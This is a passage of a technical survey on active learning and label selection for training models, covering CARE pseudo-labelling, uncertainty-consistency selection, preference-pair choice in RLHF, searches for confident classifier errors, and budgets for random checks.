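Suppose six rollouts agree, and the second network assigns a 50% chance that neither of the other two is right, a 30% chance that one is and a 20% chance that both are. The gaps in these three cases are 2.83, 5.15 and 5.66 respectively, so the expected gap is about 4.1.

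The table shows average scores, in per cent, on six maths benchmarks.

| True answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, highest entropy of answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, lowest token probabilities | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20%, largest actual gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
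| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labeling samples chosen at random or by entropy gave about the same results as majority voting alone. CARE closed 71% of the gap between training with no true answers and training with all of them for the 1.7B model, 55% for the 4B model and 88% for the 8B model.

Surprisingly, CARE has to estimate the gap but beat the version that was given it, because the two treated unlabelled problems differently. All the other methods with 20% of problems labelled trained on majority votes for the remaining 80%, including the wrong votes, and most of those runs collapsed. CARE kept at most a quarter of the votes. When Wang and colleagues retrained the other methods on the labelled problems alone, all of them improved, and CARE no longer beat all of them, though it still beat most.

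Much of CARE's lead in the table therefore comes from discarding bad pseudo-labels. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that removing the reward from wrong majorities was enough to match training with true rewards. The choice of labels also contributes, because the score fell when Wang and colleagues replaced the second network with a random choice.

The same caution applies to their most dramatic results, on puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With 20% of the true answers, the 4B model scored 29.6% under random selection, 12.8% under entropy selection and 85.3% under CARE, compared with 90.2% when it had all the true answers. The 8B model, however, did better under entropy selection (29.8%) than under random selection (10.5%). Differences this large probably depend more on when each run collapsed than on which labels were useful.

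The way CARE chooses which problems to label can also leave a blind spot uncorrected. After a warm-up period, it requests no true answers for the problems that the first network rates as most reliable. If that network wrongly rates a vote as reliable, CARE gets no true answer with which to correct either the vote or the network.

### Matching uncertainty with correctness

A few months earlier, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, had also found that classic active learning failed to beat random selection. They left unselected problems out of training, so wrong pseudo-labels can't explain the result. In a pilot with five runs per method, they trained a 0.5B model on a tenth of the MATH problems. It scored 31.0% with random problems, 30.8% with those of highest perplexity (the inverse of the average token probability in a response) and 31.1% with a set chosen to cover as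 many kinds of problem as possible. Training on all the problems gave 33.2%.

Yi and colleagues blame unstable gradients. Training raises the probability of a correct response, and a correct response with an average token probability of 0.3 leaves far more room for that than one at 0.9. The resulting updates are large and erratic. They therefore look for problems on which the model's uncertainty matches its correctness, which they measure with a standard correlation coefficient:

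r = [(Ū₁ − Ū₀)/s] × √(K₀K₁/K²)

Ū₁ is the average perplexity of the K₁ correct rollouts, Ū₀ is the average for the K₀ wrong ones, and s is the standard deviation of perplexity over all K rollouts. If four correct rollouts each have a perplexity of 1.2 and four wrong ones each have 1.6, r is −1. If the two figures are swapped, so that the wrong rollouts are the confident ones, r is +1. The method trains on the problems with the lowest r.

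To select problems during training, when there are only eight rollouts per problem, Yi and colleagues use a related score based on the advantages Aⱼ and perplexities Uⱼ:

score = (1/K) × [Σ Aⱼ/Uⱼ over correct rollouts + γ × Σ Aⱼ/Uⱼ over wrong rollouts]

A high score provably guarantees a large fall in the model's uncertainty when γ is at least 1. But γ = 0.1 worked best in the experiments, so the proof explains little of the method's success. A model can also become less uncertain without becoming more accurate.

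The table shows accuracy on MATH, in per cent, after training on 30% of the problems. The system chose these problems either once, before training, or from each batch during training.

| Selection | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, during | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.8 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 71.0 | 72.1 | 49.8 | 51.6 |
| Highest entropy | 70.3 | 71.8 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
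| Uncertainty consistency | 72.1 | 72.9 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| All problems | 73.2 | 73.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 |

Selecting by the consistency measure saves training time but doesn't reduce labelling, because the measure uses the rewards and the system therefore needs the true answer to every candidate before it can select any. Perplexity and entropy need no answers, and when the system recalculated them during training, selecting by them gave results within about a point of those from the consistency measure. Uncertainty is therefore a better guide than the pilot suggested, provided it comes from the current model.

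The measure also steers training away from confident errors. On problems with a high r, the wrong rollouts are more confident than the right ones. A model trained on the 30% of problems with the highest r did worse than one trained on a random 30%.

### Which comparisons should people judge?

Many tasks have no answer key, so people compare two outputs and choose the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each lasting one or two seconds. A reward model then learned to predict their choices from

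P(first clip preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. The agent trained on the predicted rewards.

The system trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks, this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

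Later results with robots were also mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that requesting labels where reward models disagreed helped in some environments and made no difference in others. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times the size of the budget gave a modest gain over random choice, but the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more.

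For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of comparisons as a problem of experimental design, along with the choice of which people to ask. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend comparisons that cover many kinds of response and have moderate differences in reward. If p is the probability that the first response wins, the information in a comparison grows with

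p(1 − p) × (distance between the two responses)²

where the distance is in the reward model's representation. A pair with p = 0.99 is uninformative because the winner is almost certain. A pair with p = 0.5 can be uninformative as well, if the two responses are nearly identical.

Some studies report clear gains from selecting examples. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that, for models that judge each step of a solution, 256,000 selected examples worked better than the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) offers a selection rule whose guaranteed number of labels depends on how difficult the task is.

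A different rule did better in a broader comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, selected two answers and asked a large language model which was better. It used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8B model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a reward model. The table shows gains over starting scores of 0.506 for the fine-tuned model and 0.290 for the reward model.

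| Pair selected for each prompt | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| A 32B model's answer against a 0.6B model's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones for fine-tuning and not significantly better for the reward model. Pairs with a large plausible difference in quality worked well for both, and 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs gave a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs.

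The last row complicates the lesson, because its method uses no labels and treats the larger model's response as the better one. Fine-tuning seems to benefit from clear contrasts, even predictable ones. A reward model has to judge unfamiliar responses, and it learned less from these predictable pairs than from random ones. A pair that is good for fine-tuning may therefore be a poor use of a trusted label.

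In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection while the model generated its own candidates. Their system chose the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the model. This gave no consistent advantage over random pairs in tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and each cycle of selecting and updating took about 20 times as long.

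The exception was Gemma-2B, a fragile model. With random pairs, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another, and results varied greatly between runs. With active selection, the score barely changed. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7B parameters.

Both studies used AI judges instead of people, so neither shows how selection interacts with human mistakes. Selecting by disagreement between reward models also misses any preference that all of them predict wrongly.

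### Paying people to find confident errors

Some researchers search the model's confident predictions instead of using its uncertainty as a guide. Attenberg and colleagues explain why an ordinary quality check works poorly. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and a filter correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of the rest. A reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages, on average, to find one hateful page that the filter had missed.

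The scheme of paying people to find misclassified pages took several attempts. In the first version, workers submitted pages and waited minutes to hours to hear if they had succeeded. The second version showed the filter's classification at once, but workers found it easier to submit harmless pages that the filter had flagged than hateful pages that it had missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the filter was wrong. The final version split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and paid up to 50 cents per error, after trusted reviewers had confirmed the submission.

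For hate speech, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over the filter's confidence scores. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The two approaches also found different errors, and a classifier trained on one approach's cases did poorly on the other's.

Attenberg and colleagues did not test whether retraining on the discovered pages would improve the filters. They warn that oversampling a model's biggest mistakes can be disastrous, for example when those mistakes are outliers.

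*Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public challenge in 2020 that rewarded people for finding photographs that image classifiers got wrong. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers see a simple rule that approximates how the model makes its confident predictions, and try to find cases that contradict it.

### Exploring groups of confident predictions

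Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the search, so that people only have to label the cases the system picks. It works as follows:

1. The system collects the cases that the model assigns to one class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 65%.
2. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. It asks for the true label of one random case from each group.
4. It then keeps choosing the group with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average yield of errors so far, minus labelling costs. The other is a bonus for groups with few checks.

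The second number keeps the system from dropping a group after one unlucky draw. The system also discounts old results, because each error it finds leaves fewer errors in that group.

In the test on cats and dogs, the search repeatedly checked groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the classifier's training data, and checked white cats less often. When allowed to check 20% of the confident predictions, it did better than choosing cases at random, by lowest confidence, or by least similarity to the training data.

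The method assumes that errors cluster and that the features used for grouping can separate them from correct predictions. If either assumption fails, the search is no better than chance.

Under the 65% threshold, many ordinary mistakes also count as discoveries. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that the search should instead target groups of predictions with more errors than the model's confidence implies. Among 100 predictions with 90% confidence, ten errors are normal, but 30 suggest a blind spot. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) likewise notes that some errors are expected at any confidence below 100%.

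Some confident errors can be found without labeling each case. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes hand-written consistency checks, such as one that flags objects flickering in and out of a video. These checks caught errors where the model's confidence was as high as the 94th percentile, but only the kinds of errors that someone had thought to write a check for.

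### How many random checks are enough?

A random check requires no theory about where the errors are. If a blind spot covers a share q of all cases and the model is wrong on every one of them, the chance that n random checks include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q). A blind spot covering 1% of cases takes 299 checks, whether the system handles ten thousand cases or ten million. The missed hate speech makes up one page in 20,000 and takes about 60,000 checks, so paying people to search for examples makes more sense there.

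Random checks are also informative when they find no errors. If 299 random checks find none, a true error rate of 1% or more is unlikely. Checking only uncertain cases can't support that conclusion.

Most budgets can cover both kinds of check. Suppose a team can label 1,000 of 100,000 cases. The model is unsure about 10% of the cases and gets 40% of those wrong. A further 1% lie in a blind spot, and the model is right about everything else.

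| Labels for uncertain cases | Labels for random cases | Errors found, on average | Errors found in the blind spot, on average | Chance of finding the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 900 | 100 | 365 | 1 | 63% |
| 700 | 300 | 295 | 3 | 95% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | Over 99.9% |

If the team moves 300 labels to random cases, it will find about a quarter fewer errors overall but have a 95% chance of finding the blind spot. Drawing at random from only the confident cases would give the same chance with 269 labels.

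Three labels out of 1,000 would have little effect on training alone. Importance weights would make them count as much as the 1,000 cases they represent, but an estimate from three labels is very noisy. A better response to the first hit is to label more cases like it, as Lakkaraju and colleagues' search does.

Few studies test mixed budgets directly. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) comes close, with a simulated robot that learned from an initial set of comparisons and then from ten more per round. Choosing the later comparisons by disagreement between reward models always beat choosing them at random, with the largest advantage after 50 initial comparisons and smaller ones after 25 or 100. Probably 25 were too few for the disagreement to be informative, and 100 were already enough to train a good reward model.

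CARE could also assign a share of its labels at random. One pass through the DAPO problems takes about 270 steps, so spending one of the 13 labels at each step on a random problem would give a 93% chance of hitting a blind spot that covers 1% of the set. Even if all eight rollouts on that problem were wrong, the label would give the first network an example of a vote it should not have rated as reliable, and the developers would learn which problem needs a worked solution.
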